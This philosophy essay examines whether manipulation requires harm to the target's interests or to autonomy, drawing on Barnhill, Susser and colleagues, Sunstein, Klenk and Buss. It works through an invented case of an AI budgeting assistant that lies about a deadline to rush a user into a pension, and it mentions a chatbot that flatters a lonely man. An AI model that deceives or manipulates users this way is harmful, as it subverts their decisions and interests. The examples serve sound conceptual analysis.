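# Harm to Interests and Harm to Autonomy as Conditions for Manipulation

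## What manipulation, interests and autonomy mean in this dispute

Manipulation is a form of influence over what another person believes, feels, wants or does. Philosophers usually distinguish it from rational persuasion and coercion. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as offering someone reasons they can evaluate, and coercion as constraining someone's options until the only rational course is the one the coercer intends. A doctor who explains a test result persuades, and a robber with a knife coerces. Manipulation involves neither the robber's threat nor the doctor's honest explanation, but people who agree on this still disagree about what it does involve.

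The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) begins with a man called Irving, who has failed to argue Tonya out of a plan and turns to other methods. He might exaggerate the plan's drawbacks, make her feel guilty about it, nag her, threaten to sulk, or get her to doubt her own judgment so that she leans on his. Most people would call at least some of this manipulation, but the tactics have little in common on the surface. Exaggeration deceives her, while nagging happens in full view. (Writers on free will also use "manipulation" for the wholesale reprogramming of a mind, by neurosurgery or indoctrination. The dispute here is about Irving's kind.)

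What counts as manipulation now has practical consequences. AI developers have begun to mention harmful manipulation in the documents they publish with new models, and the European Union's AI Act prohibits some manipulative techniques, as Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues note in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). Tests and prohibitions need a rule for what counts as manipulation, and there are three main candidates. Some people hold that an influence is manipulative only if it harms the interests of the person it targets. Others require harm to that person's autonomy, the capacity to govern one's choices by one's own reasons and values. A third group considers only how the influence works, regardless of its effects.

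### Which influences are manipulative, and when manipulation is wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation separates an identification question (which influences are manipulative?) from an evaluation question (is manipulation always wrong, and if not, when and why?). The answer to one limits the possible answers to the other. Suppose someone defines manipulation as every influence other than rational persuasion and coercion, and also believes that manipulation is wrong whatever the stakes. They would have to condemn dressing up for a job interview, since one smart outfit on one day gives the interviewer almost no evidence about the candidate. Few people would accept that conclusion, so at least one of the two answers needs to be revised.

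"Wrong" can also mean more than one thing. Hardly anyone thinks an interrogator acts wrongly on balance if he manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, but there are different ways to explain why. If manipulation is *pro tanto* wrong, it always counts against an act, but here the lives he saves outweigh it. He should still prefer an honest method if one would work as well. If manipulation is only *prima facie* wrong, there is a presumption against it that a case like this one cancels altogether, so he has no moral reason to look for an honest method.

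Harm can be proposed as a condition for an act to count as manipulation, which answers the identification question, or as what makes manipulation wrong, which answers the evaluation question. Much confusion comes from not noticing which claim is being made. Suppose a man exaggerates how alarming his brother's mole looks, and the frightened brother goes to a doctor, who catches a cancer early. Someone who accepts the first claim will say that the man did not manipulate his brother. Someone who accepts only the second will say that he did, but that it wasn't wrong. Neither blames him, but they disagree about whether a rule against manipulation applies to him, so anyone drafting such a rule needs to know which view to follow.

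Both claims also come in weaker forms. On the identification question, the philosopher Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition says that a manipulator leads the target to believe, want or feel something that she ideally would not, and that this kind of lapse is "typically not in her self-interest". On the evaluation question, few if any people defend the claim that manipulation is wrong only when, and only because, it harms the target, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry. It is more plausible that harm, where it occurs, makes a manipulative act worse than it already was.

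Claims about autonomy have the same double life. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, observe that it is not always clear whether writers who link manipulation to lost autonomy mean to define manipulation or to explain what is bad about it. (Some people also write the wrongness into the definition, so that calling an act manipulation already condemns it.)

### Interests

A person's interests, or welfare, are whatever makes life go better or worse *for that person*. Giving money to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but that doesn't settle whether it is good for the giver.

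The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes three standard, competing theories of welfare. According to hedonism, welfare is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. According to desire theories, it is the fulfilment of a person's desires, which most defenders assess over a whole life rather than moment by moment. According to objective-list theories, some things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people, and not merely because people enjoy or want them.

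Whether an influence harmed someone can depend on which theory of well-being we use. Suppose a chatbot flatters a lonely man into spending long, pleasant evenings talking to it. A hedonist counts the pleasant evenings, in themselves, as a gain. A desire theorist asks whether this is how he wanted to spend his life. An objective list theorist who counts friendship as a good may see the friends he never made as a loss, even if he never misses them.

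An objective list of what makes a life good can include autonomy itself, on the grounds that living one's own life in an informed and reflective way is part of living well. For anyone who holds that theory, all damage to autonomy is also damage to interests, so the first two views of manipulation become harder to distinguish. They differ most clearly when "interests" refers to things like money, health and time.

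### Autonomy

Autonomy is self-government. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) groups the conditions that philosophers place on it into two families, competence and authenticity. Competence includes rational thought, self-control and freedom from systematic self-deception. Authenticity requires that the desires and values a person acts on are in some sense that person's own. A person can have either without the other. Someone in a panic may be unable to think clearly even though all her values are her own, while a man who grew up in a cult may reason flawlessly from values that its leader instilled in him.

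Authenticity is much the harder of the two to define. A common proposal is that a desire is my own if I would endorse it on reflection. Harry Frankfurt's influential version requires a second-order desire, which is a desire about one's desires. For example, I want a drink, and I also want that desire to be the one that moves me to act. But a manipulator who can tamper with the first desire can presumably tamper with the second. Requiring a further endorsement of the second desire raises the same problem again, and so does every endorsement after that. Some philosophers respond by asking how the person came to have the value. Others abandon endorsement and treat autonomy as a set of competences, chiefly the capacity to respond to reasons.

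Autonomy also varies in scope. A person can be autonomous in general but lack autonomy over one activity, like a smoker who runs her life well but cannot control her smoking. So someone who alleges that a sales trick undermined a customer's autonomy may mean only that she failed to govern that one choice, not that she lost the general ability to govern herself.

### Process harm and outcome harm

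Researchers who study AI systems tend to put the dispute in a different vocabulary. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, distinguish outcome harms, which come from the result of an influence, from process harms, which come from the manipulative elements in how it works. Rational persuasion does no process harm in their scheme, but it can still end badly. An AI system might give someone sound reasons to eat more healthily, and that person might go on to develop an eating disorder. Manipulation does process harm in every case and may or may not do outcome harm as well. (They add a sensible proviso: arguments in technical language that the listener cannot follow are not rational persuasion, however sound they are.)

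Akbulut and colleagues, several of whom worked on the earlier paper, hold that outcome harm requires the influence to change the target's belief or behaviour, and the change to be bad for the target. Process harm requires neither. They argue that manipulation always involves process harm because it fails to respect the target's deliberation and tries to subvert it.

The word "tries" matters because it covers failed attempts, which may or may not cause process harm. A trick that the target sees through causes none if process harm means damage to the person's actual deliberation, but it does cause harm if the harm lies in the disrespect. Akbulut and colleagues lean towards the second reading, since they allow that manipulation attempts can harm people regardless of their impact. El-Sayed and colleagues define an output as manipulative if it exploits biases or misrepresents information in ways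 *likely* to degrade the person's decision-making, so a trick that usually works would count even when it fails.

Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, argue that a person can fall for manipulation while remaining fully autonomous, so anyone who claims that a manipulative process reduces the target's autonomy has to show it with evidence. If they are right, the second and third views of manipulation differ more than the talk of process harm suggests.

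### An invented example: Ana's pension

Ana uses an AI budgeting assistant, which steers her towards one of two pensions. Either would reduce her present spending by £300 a year. The low-fee pension would add £500 a year to her later income, and the high-fee pension would add £100.

Whether either is good for her depends on how much she cares about spending now compared with income later. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight she gives to present spending, so that 1 − *w* is the weight she gives to later income. Compared with having no pension at all, her gain is:

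- low-fee pension: 500(1 − *w*) − 300*w*
- high-fee pension: 100(1 − *w*) − 300*w*

If *w* is 0.4, the low-fee pension gives her 300 − 120 = +180, and the high-fee pension gives her 60 − 120 = −60. For somebody who cared more about the present, with *w* = 0.7, even the low-fee pension comes out at −60. These sums use Ana's own weights, so they are closest to a desire theory of welfare. A hedonist would want to know how much she will enjoy the money. The sums also assume that the assistant does not change her weights.

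The assistant can invent a deadline, telling Ana that the offer closes at midnight when it does not, so that she signs before thinking it through. This is a common technique. Susser and colleagues mention countdown clocks that pressure shoppers, and false urgency or scarcity is one of the eight manipulative cues that Akbulut and colleagues look for in a model's replies. Alternatively, the assistant can give accurate, open reasons by setting out the fees and the fund's record, leaving out nothing relevant that was known at the time, and letting her take as long as she likes. Open reasons can still lead her to the worse product if the high-fee fund has a record good enough to justify its charges but then does badly.

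Two products and two methods make four cases. In a fifth, the deadline does not work.

| Case | What happens | Ana's gain at *w* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open, low-fee | Accurate reasons lead her to the low-fee pension | +180 |
| Deadline, low-fee | The invented deadline rushes her into the low-fee pension | +180 |
| Open, high-fee | Accurate reasons lead her to the high-fee pension, which does badly | −60 |
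| Deadline, high-fee | The invented deadline rushes her into the high-fee pension | −60 |
| Failed deadline | She checks, finds that there is no deadline and buys nothing | 0 |

Those who require harm to interests count only the high-fee sale by deadline as manipulation, because the other two deadlines leave Ana no worse off and the open high-fee sale harms her without any trick. Those who require harm to autonomy count both sales by deadline, because each time Ana signs due to a falsehood that cut her thinking short, while the failed deadline leaves her in control of her choice. Those who look only at the process count all three deadlines, including the one she saw through, because the assistant did the same thing each time.

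Nobody in the dispute counts the open high-fee sale as manipulation, although Ana loses by it. Harm alone cannot be the test, as Jongepier and Klenk point out, because coercion also harms people, and so do many influences that are neither coercive nor manipulative. The parties disagree about the low-fee deadline and the failed one, though even there the division is not sharp. Barnhill's word "typically" might make the low-fee deadline count as manipulation, if invented deadlines usually harm the people who believe them. Susser and colleagues, who hold that the basic harm is lost autonomy, would probably call the failed deadline an unsuccessful attempt at manipulation, since they think manipulation succeeds only when the target is unaware of what the manipulator is doing.

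## The view that manipulation must damage the target's interests

People often influence one another without offering reasons. *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen 2025) gives the examples of a customer who smiles at a clerk in the hope of better service and someone who pats a discouraged colleague on the shoulder. We wouldn't normally call either of them manipulative, but we would readily call a con man manipulative if he used the same gestures. A natural explanation is that the con man damages his victim's interests, while the pat on the shoulder does the colleague no harm.

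The best reason for including harm to interests in the definition is that it excludes the smiles, the pats and the job candidate's smart outfit, which a broader definition would count as manipulation. Theatre is a similar case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats playing on the emotions in drama, like misdirection in games, as manipulation that may not be wrong at all. Someone who accepts an interest condition can say more simply that the audience wasn't manipulated, because it is no worse off. The same goes for a nervous guest whom a tactful host calms with half-sincere compliments.

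The condition conflicts with our expectations in some cases. Cohen thinks a sentimental film that heaps up tragedies to make us cry may well be manipulative even if the audience enjoys it, and plenty of film critics would agree. Besides doing harm, the con man differs from the colleague in trying to make his victim think less clearly, and that might be what we object to.

### Barnhill's definition

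Anne Barnhill's 2014 definition, which hedges its interest condition, opens with "directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires, or emotions". The word "directly" restricts the definition to influence on a person's mind rather than her circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with Joel Rudinow's story of a malingerer who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He fools a police officer into believing that he is about to kill himself, and the officer takes him to the hospital. The psychiatrist there sees through the act, but hospital rules require her to admit him anyway. The malingerer directly influences the officer's beliefs but changes only the psychiatrist's options.

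The next clause requires that the target "falls short of ideals for belief, desire, or emotion". Here Barnhill builds on Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996). Ideally, we have true beliefs and attend to the relevant ones, want what we think we have reason to want, and feel emotions that fit the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, which the thesis *Manipulation and Influence* retells, Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing a restaurant. When Gretel picks one that Hansel dislikes, he sulks. He wants her to give his tastes more weight than they deserve on her night to choose, though he tells her nothing false and she already knew what he likes.

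Noggle's account has no condition about interests. Barnhill adds that the target must fall short in a way that is "typically not in her self-interest", or else "likely not in her self-interest in the present context". A lapse can meet this condition because of how such lapses usually affect people or because of how this one will probably affect the target, so the target doesn't have to end up worse off. For instance, an insincere compliment is usually harmless, but it is likely to hurt a man who is deciding whether to lend the flatterer his savings.

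*Manipulation and Influence* quotes a case that Barnhill used to motivate the link with self-interest. A president's adviser believes that re-election would be best for him but worries that he isn't trying hard enough. He went to Yale and feels intense competitive malice towards Princeton graduates, so she reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. She is deliberately stirring up an emotion that is far from ideal, but Barnhill thinks that this is not manipulation. The obvious explanation is that the adviser is helping the president to get something that is good for him.

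The thesis then changes one detail. The opponent went somewhere else, and the adviser *lies* about Princeton. The president benefits exactly as much as before, but now it looks as though she has manipulated him, which suggests that his interests weren't deciding the matter in the first place. (The thesis has its own explanation of the original case: the adviser may think that this rivalry, however childish, is appropriate for a man like him, in which case she isn't trying to make him fall short of anything.)

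### What "typically" rescues, and what it costs

Barnhill's readers tend to drop the hedge in her definition. Michael Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, says she holds that manipulation must hurt the target's self-interest. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2015), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, quotes the hedge in full but then objects that her definition leaves out influence that is good for the target. He points out that you might be manipulated into buying a car and end up enjoying it very much.

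The hedge lets Barnhill count the car case as manipulation, because people whom a salesman tricks into a purchase typically do badly out of it, even if one buyer gets lucky. The lie about Princeton also counts, because believing falsehoods about one's rivals usually hurts a campaign. So the hedge deals with the most obvious counterexamples, in which a generally harmful kind of trick happens to turn out well.

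But every lapse belongs to many kinds. In the original case, where the reminder is true, the president's lapse could be classed as "acting out of malice", which is typically bad for people, and Barnhill would then have to say that the adviser manipulated the president. Barnhill's verdict depends on a narrower description, "using an old rivalry as a spur towards one's own goals", which is typically fine. If we're allowed to narrow the description that far, a defender of the lying adviser can do it too, since "believing a motivating falsehood from a loyal adviser" might also be good for people on the whole.

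"Typically" is vague in a second way, even once we have agreed on the kind. Suppose the budgeting assistant in the pension example uses its invented deadline on 1,000 customers who all have Ana's weights. It sells the low-fee pension to 400 of them, who each gain 180, and the high-fee pension to the other 600, who each lose 60. Most customers are worse off, but the gains add up to 72,000 and the losses to 36,000, so the average customer is 36 better off. The deadline is therefore typically harmful if "typically" means "in most cases", but not if it means "on average".

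Someone writing a rule could remove much of this vagueness by fixing the kind in advance, for instance as "false deadlines in the sale of financial products", and saying how to count. The rule would then get some individual cases wrong. That may be acceptable in a regulation, but it is less acceptable in a definition meant for deciding whether Ana was manipulated.

### Why manipulation usually harms people

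Barnhill's hedge assumes a regular connection between manipulation and harm. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, a chapter of his book on the subject, offers an explanation of why there should be one. He draws on John Stuart Mill and Friedrich Hayek, who argued against coercion on the grounds that people generally know their own interests better than outsiders do, and applies the same argument to manipulation. A manipulator replaces the choice of the person whose life is affected with that of an outsider, who probably lacks critical information.

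In the 2015 article, Sunstein also asks why a manipulator who has the other person's interests at heart wouldn't simply inform or persuade them. One tempting answer is that the manipulator wants something for himself that an honest account of the facts wouldn't get him. Sunstein compares such a manipulator to a thief, who takes something without real consent.

If both points are right, a norm against manipulation will protect people's welfare most of the time without anyone having to work out what is good for whom. Sunstein calls the norm a heuristic. It can fail when the manipulator is both well informed and cares about the person. A devoted parent who misunderstands what her son wants from life will still steer him badly, and so will a salesman who understands him but doesn't care about him. Shafir (2015), in *Manipulated as a Way of Life*, gives the exception much more weight. He wants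 regulators to deal with egregious and harmful manipulation but thinks we should be more willing to manipulate people for good ends.

Sunstein's argument explains why manipulation is bad, when it is, but doesn't define it. In his view, an influence is manipulative when it doesn't sufficiently engage the person's capacity for reflection and deliberation, and this definition doesn't refer to welfare. He is explicit in *Manipulation* (2025) that we can define the term before judging the act, and that a manipulative act might be good. He therefore doesn't hold that manipulation must damage the target's interests. He thinks it often does, and that this is one of two reasons to object to it.

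In *A Welfarist Approach to Manipulation*, Jonathan Baron tries to tie the definition of manipulation more closely to welfare. He proposes that good reflection is open-minded and serves the decision-maker's own goals, and that manipulation is designed to prevent either such reflection or the choice it would lead to. But an influence designed to do this can fail, or succeed without harming the target, so even this welfarist definition does not require actual harm.

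### What regulators get from it

Harm matters more to Sunstein when he turns to the law. If manipulation is any influence that doesn't engage people's deliberation enough, it occurs in every election campaign and most families, and much of it does little or no harm. He thinks the costs of regulating it in general would far exceed the benefits. In *The Right Not To Be Manipulated*, another chapter of the book, Sunstein (2025) warns that a general legal right could be both vague and too broad. He would begin with particular practices, such as hidden terms and automatic enrolment in programmes that take people's money and time.

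One of the examples at the start of the book shows the appeal of prohibiting harmful manipulation first. A beach hotel advertises rooms at $200 a night but leaves out resort, cleaning and beach fees totaling another $90. An official could argue for a long time about whether the advertisement sufficiently engaged a guest's capacity for reflection, but could see the extra $90 on the bill. However, this argument is about which manipulative acts to prohibit first, and it would hold even if harm were not part of the definition of manipulation. Someone can think the law should concentrate on harmful manipulation because they believe some manipulation is harmless.

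### Goodin's test: the target's will

The political theorist Robert Goodin focused on people's will, whereas Barnhill focuses on their interests. In his 1980 book *Manipulatory Politics*, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he tested for manipulation by asking whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is "contrary to the putative will of those subject to it". A person's putative will is what we would presume she wants, so an observer can apply the test without knowing for certain what she wants.

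What people want is often good for them, but a lie can go against their will without harming their interests, or the reverse. Suppose a man is content to smoke, and his sister gets him to stop by inventing a story about contaminated tobacco. The lie does him good, but Goodin's test counts it as manipulation because she deceived him against his presumed will. Now suppose a gambler would love an excuse to stay at the table, and the casino's host falsely tells him that the last train has gone. He stays and loses his savings. The lie damaged his interests, but it is much less clear that it went against his will.

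It is also unclear what the target's will is supposed to be about. If the second question is about the deception itself, almost any deceptive influence satisfies it, since hardly anyone wants to be deceived, and it adds very little to the first. If it is about the result, the test comes close to an interest condition based on a desire theory of welfare. Gregory Whitfield's *On the concept of political manipulation* (2020) argues that Goodin's definition conflicts with our considered judgments, and proposes a replacement that depends on what the *manipulator* takes the target's will to be. That makes the test easier to state, but moves it further from anything that happens to the target.

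Goodin's requirement of deception also excludes Hansel's case, because Hansel sulks openly. City Ethics' *Summer Reading* notes that even among the cases of political manipulation he catalogued, Goodin found only a few "ethically worrisome".

### Attempts that fail

If manipulation requires harm, the assistant's invented deadline was not manipulation, because Ana saw through it and was not harmed. This seems to excuse the assistant because Ana was alert.

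Barnhill's hedge softens the harm requirement, but it doesn't help in this case because her definition also requires that the target actually fall short of an ideal, and Ana didn't.

A better reply is that "manipulate" is a success verb, like "persuade". If I give you excellent reasons and you are unmoved, I haven't persuaded you. Sunstein quotes T. M. Wilkinson, who also requires success and defines manipulation as "intentionally and successfully influencing someone using methods that pervert choice". Noggle, by contrast, defines manipulative action as an attempt. *Manipulation and Influence* offers a way to keep both ideas, since someone whose trick changes nothing has not manipulated anybody but has still *acted manipulatively*.

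A defender of the interest condition can accept this and still explain the attempt in terms of harm. Acting manipulatively would mean trying to produce a lapse that would typically leave the person worse off. On this account, the failed deadline was manipulative even though it did no harm. I think this reply succeeds, but a rule based on it would have to depend on what a trick tends to do rather than what it did to Ana, which makes it somewhat less simple than pointing to a loss on a bill.

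### Harm that falls on someone else

The police officer in Rudinow's story loses little by being fooled, though the hospital loses a bed. Cohen gives a clearer example, in which you manipulate a man into being furious with a woman he works with, and she is the one who suffers. Something has gone wrong at work, and you know that he will suspect her at once, so you report it truthfully but wait a few sentences before mentioning that a third person was responsible. By then he is already angry with her, and the correction never quite calms him.

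The hedge helps here. People who are angry with the wrong person typically damage their own friendships and make poor decisions, so Barnhill can say that his lapse was of a harmful kind even if he escaped the consequences. This is harder to say of the police officer. We want officers to take suicide threats seriously, and one who is occasionally fooled is probably better off than one who is always suspicious.

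One could insist that the officer was harmed anyway, because having true beliefs is part of what makes a life go well. On some objective-list theories that is correct. But then every false belief damages the believer's interests, and the condition no longer excludes white lies and half-meant compliments, as it was meant to. One could instead say that the malingerer wronged the hospital and merely used the officer. That would be consistent, but it conflicts with the ordinary judgment that the officer is the person in the story who was manipulated.

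In another of Cohen's cases, nobody is harmed. Gabby doesn't mind whether she gets option A or option D. Daphne badly wants her to choose D, so she leads Gabby there through B and C, giving sensible reasons at each step and never revealing the plan. Cohen thinks Daphne has manipulated her. If he is right, the hedge can't help, because Gabby hasn't fallen short of any ideal. But this judgment is less secure than the one about the officer, and a defender of Barnhill could reasonably say that Daphne was only being strategic.

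### Why so few philosophers think that only harm makes manipulation wrong

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry explains why few people defend the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. If that view were true, manipulating someone for their own good could never be even slightly wrong. Showing that people were better off for being nudged would also settle the argument over nudges, which steer choices without removing any options, and it plainly doesn't. Patricia Greenspan describes the main philosophical approaches to manipulation in terms of violations of autonomy and violations of trust.

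A defender of Barnhill can reply that this bears only on the evaluation question, while her definition answers the identification question. That reply is consistent but a little strange, because if harm isn't what we object to in manipulation, it is hard to see why an act should need any connection with harm before we can object to it as manipulation.

Sunstein's rule of thumb suggests a stronger reply. If most manipulators are selfish or don't know what their targets want, and we can seldom tell which ones are exceptions, then it makes sense to disapprove of all manipulation. We should expect that disapproval to persist even when a philosopher stipulates that a particular manipulator is wise and kind. Our unease about beneficial manipulation would then be a sensible habit, so it would not be evidence that anything besides harm matters.

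That probably accounts for some of the unease. It is a weaker explanation of a reaction Sunstein describes, in which people who learn they have been manipulated ask why they weren't allowed to decide for themselves. The owner of the much-loved car can ask that too, even though she knows she came out ahead. Sunstein's second objection to manipulation, a Kantian one, is that it deprives people of agency and insults their dignity. That objection applies to her whether or not she likes the car.

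## The view that manipulation must undermine autonomy

People who define manipulation by its damage to autonomy think the car owner's complaint is enough by itself. On their view, the salesman harmed her by taking over her decision, however good the car turned out to be.

Defenders of this view usually start from a remark by the philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". A mugger leaves his victim's judgment intact and even relies on it, since she has to see that handing over her purse is sensible. Afterwards she can say exactly why she did it. The car's owner probably can't, because the reasons she would have given on the day were incomplete.

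Some of the best cases for this view come from elections. A single vote hardly ever changes how the voter's own life goes, so a campaign that secretly plays on a man's fears to win his vote barely affects his interests. Most people would still call this serious manipulation, and the interest condition does not easily explain why. The autonomy condition can, since, as Susser and colleagues argue, we value democratic institutions only because we think citizens can make up their own minds.

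Raz's word "perverts" needs explaining, though. It is too broad if it covers every influence that isn't rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry mentions graphic warnings about smoking, and appeals to the Golden Rule that ask people to imagine being treated the same way. Both can influence people more through feelings than through facts, and neither seems manipulative.

### From hidden influence to lost autonomy

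Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum solve this problem by asking whether the target is aware of the influence, rather than whether the influence is rational. They define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Almost everyone has some of these weaknesses, such as a tendency to copy other people's choices. Others are particular to one person, such as a teenager's insecurity on a bad evening. In a longer article, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World* (2019), they add that only hiddenness is strictly necessary, and that manipulators keep their influence hidden by exploiting weaknesses.

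The longer article describes a car dealership manager who wants her sales team to work late in summer. She could point out that shoppers stay out longer on light evenings, offer overtime pay, or threaten to sack anyone who refuses. In each case the staff know what they are deciding about. But if she makes the threat without the authority to carry it out, they still know she is pressing them but are wrong about how. Susser and colleagues count this as manipulation.

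Their argument that hidden influence damages autonomy starts by conceding that nobody decides free of outside influence. Raz calls an autonomous person only "part author of his own life". Someone is a part author because she treats her own reasons as the ones that settle what she does. If she knows that somebody is trying to sway her, she can take that into account, perhaps by discounting the advice or getting a second opinion. She can't do this when the influence is hidden. Her competence then suffers because she is deliberating with a mistaken picture of her situation, and her authenticity suffers because she can't endorse a motive she can't see. She may end up pursuing ends she never chose, or acting for reasons that aren't her own.

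This argument does not depend on the outcome of the choice. Susser and colleagues accept that a person can be manipulated into a choice she would have made anyway. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to pick his own furniture and write his own lectures even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do these things better.

Proponents of this view treat harm to welfare as a consequence of harm to autonomy. People who govern themselves generally look after their own interests, so people who lose that ability generally end up worse off. If this is right, it explains why Barnhill could say that the lapses manipulators cause are "typically" bad for the target. It also means that a regulator who only protects consumers' money leaves the underlying harm to autonomy unaddressed.

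### Hidden influences and hidden reasons

The argument is weakest where it moves from a hidden influence to a hidden reason. Susser and colleagues describe a woman who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. In one version, friends who don't want to drink alone put the finest martinis in front of her. Susser and colleagues say this isn't manipulation, since she can see what her friends are trying to do. In another version, different friends know that she worries about her weight, and they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She decides not to drink. Susser and colleagues say these friends have manipulated her, because she acted on someone else's reasons.

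But she was worried about her weight before her friends did anything. If the articles were accurate, she learned something relevant and drew a sensible conclusion from it. She just didn't know why they appeared that day. She might be annoyed to find out, but it is hard to see what she would reconsider. By contrast, Ana, who signed up for a pension because of an invented deadline, loses her reason for hurrying once she learns the truth.

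Sunstein has a related worry that "hidden" is too hard to define. He asks whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't have to, because people can roughly guess why the warnings are there. They count an influence as hidden when it defeats reliable assumptions of this kind. If the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to require the warnings, hoping that smokers would take up drinking instead, they say the public would rightly feel manipulated.

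Perhaps it would, but cigarettes are just as dangerous whoever arranged the warning, and someone who gave up smoking because of the danger seems to have made that choice as autonomously as anyone does. A defender of the autonomy condition would do better to say that concealment damages autonomy only when it distorts the reasons the target acts on. This means giving up the verdict on the calorie articles, but few people will want to keep it.

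### Pressure that hides nothing

Some manipulation seems to involve no concealment, as when a teenager openly nags his parents for a new phone. Michael Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless* (2022), argues from such cases that manipulation doesn't have to be covert. In one case, which he takes from Barnhill, Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father tells her all weekend that he and her mother will be sick with fear if she goes. She feels so guilty that she cancels. In another, from Moti Gorin, a man competing for a promotion tries to make his rival, a recovering alcoholic, relapse. He drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness, without hiding what he is doing.

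Susser and colleagues deny that these are cases of manipulation. If the target can't resist, they say, she has been coerced, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has simply been moved by bad reasons. This doesn't fit their own definitions very well. They define coercion as working on the target's options, but staying sober is still an acceptable option for the rival, and the best one, however strong her craving is. Her colleague isn't persuading her in their sense either, since he isn't appealing to her judgment about what would serve her own ends.

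In their shorter article, they suggest that most open guilt trips are failed attempts at covert ones. That may be true of some guilt trips, but the teenager never tried to hide anything.

They still have a good reason to hold on to hiddenness. Klenk points out that it clearly separates manipulation from coercion. Without it, a theorist has to explain what is wrong with an influence that the target understands and willingly goes along with, and why an influence she goes along with unwillingly isn't just coercion.

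An autonomy theorist can answer this without bringing hiddenness back, because self-government takes self-control as well as knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry reports Michael Cholbi's suggestion that manipulators can wear down people's resistance until those people form intentions that don't reflect their considered values. A parent who gives in at her son's fortieth request for a phone still thinks the phone is a bad idea. She has acceptable alternatives, so her son hasn't coerced her, but she has failed to govern her choice.

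So the open cases count against the hiddenness requirement but not against the autonomy condition. Under that condition, though, whether they involve manipulation depends on how the target reached the decision. If Janice thought about her parents' distress and decided that it mattered more than a holiday, she governed herself, and on this view her father only pressed her. If guilt kept her from considering anything else, he manipulated her. Anyone who thinks the father's behaviour was manipulative either way will want a test based on what he did rather than on how it affected Janice.

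### Losing some autonomy without losing all of it

In *Autonomy and online manipulation*, Klenk and Hancock argue that manipulation can leave a person fully autonomous. They hold that manipulation is linked to lost autonomy only as a matter of fact, in the way that bottles are often plastic, and not by definition, in the way that bachelors are unmarried. They imagine an app called Breakthrough that helps users throw off social expectations. It reminds them of their goals and prompts them to reconsider their motives. Cordula uses it avidly, drops several old friends and trains for a triathlon, and on reflection she endorses all of it. Klenk and Hancock judge that she is autonomous, but that she also seems manipulated because the app has such a hold on her life.

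Readers may not share that second judgment. Cordula chose an app that promotes reflection, and it did what she wanted. If it also has a strong influence on her that she can't see past, that is a reason to doubt she is fully autonomous.

Their more general argument, which doesn't rest on Cordula, is the familiar regress about endorsement. Manipulation could have occurred at any stage, and a theory that required a history entirely free of manipulation would leave nobody autonomous. This is a problem for anyone who says that manipulated people aren't autonomous, but it is less of a problem for someone who says that manipulation leaves people with less control over a choice than they would otherwise have had. A person can lose some control and still have enough to count as autonomous.

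### Buss's objection

Sarah Buss challenged the link between manipulation and autonomy more broadly in 2005. She argued that our duty not to manipulate or deceive each other has "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry divides her argument into two parts.

Buss first argues that manipulated people still choose. A manipulator normally counts on his target to make a decision, and Buss holds that he doesn't undermine her autonomy if he leaves that decision to her. Massimo Renzo makes a similar point in his own account, on which a manipulator exploits a person's ability to respond to reasons without destroying it. If Buss is right, undermining autonomy can't be part of the definition of manipulation either.

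One reply in the entry is that false beliefs and pressure reduce people's ability to achieve ends that they have chosen autonomously. This works well for the high-fee sale by deadline, because Ana wanted the best balance between present and future income and the deadline made that harder to achieve. It works badly for the low-fee sale, where the same lie led her to a pension that served her ends. If losing autonomy means failing to achieve one's ends, she lost none, and the autonomy condition gives the same result as a condition about her interests.

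To count the low-fee sale as manipulation, the defender has to say that autonomy consists in control over the choice, not in success. Ana did choose, as Buss says. But her choice didn't depend on the pension's merits in the way she thought, since the assistant could have used the same lie to rush her into the worse pension. That seems a fair description of what she lost, and it is compatible with her having chosen.

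Buss also argues that an autonomous person wouldn't reject all manipulation. She calls manipulation and deception "pervasive forms of human interaction which are often quite benign and even valuable", and her main example is romantic love. People who are courting hide their irritations, time their phone calls and pretend to be less keen than they are. It is reasonable to call much of this manipulation, and few people would want a courtship without any of it.

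The entry suggests that a defender could deny that manipulation is wrong when an autonomous person would accept it. This saves the claim about wrongness but not the definition, because if courtship is manipulative and leaves autonomy intact, manipulation doesn't have to undermine autonomy.

The idea of reliable assumptions is more useful here. People on a first date assume that the other person is on their best behaviour and make allowances for it, so ordinary charm takes away little control. They don't make allowances for a suitor who lies about his job and invents a divorce, so his deception takes away more. Martin and Strudler, in *Much Ado About Truth*, resist Buss along similar lines. They suggest that bad seduction is wrong because it is deceptive, and that deception, when it is wrong, is wrong because it violates autonomy. Greenspan partly agrees with Buss. She thinks autonomy is less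 central to small-scale personal relationships than elsewhere, though it still sets important limits on them.

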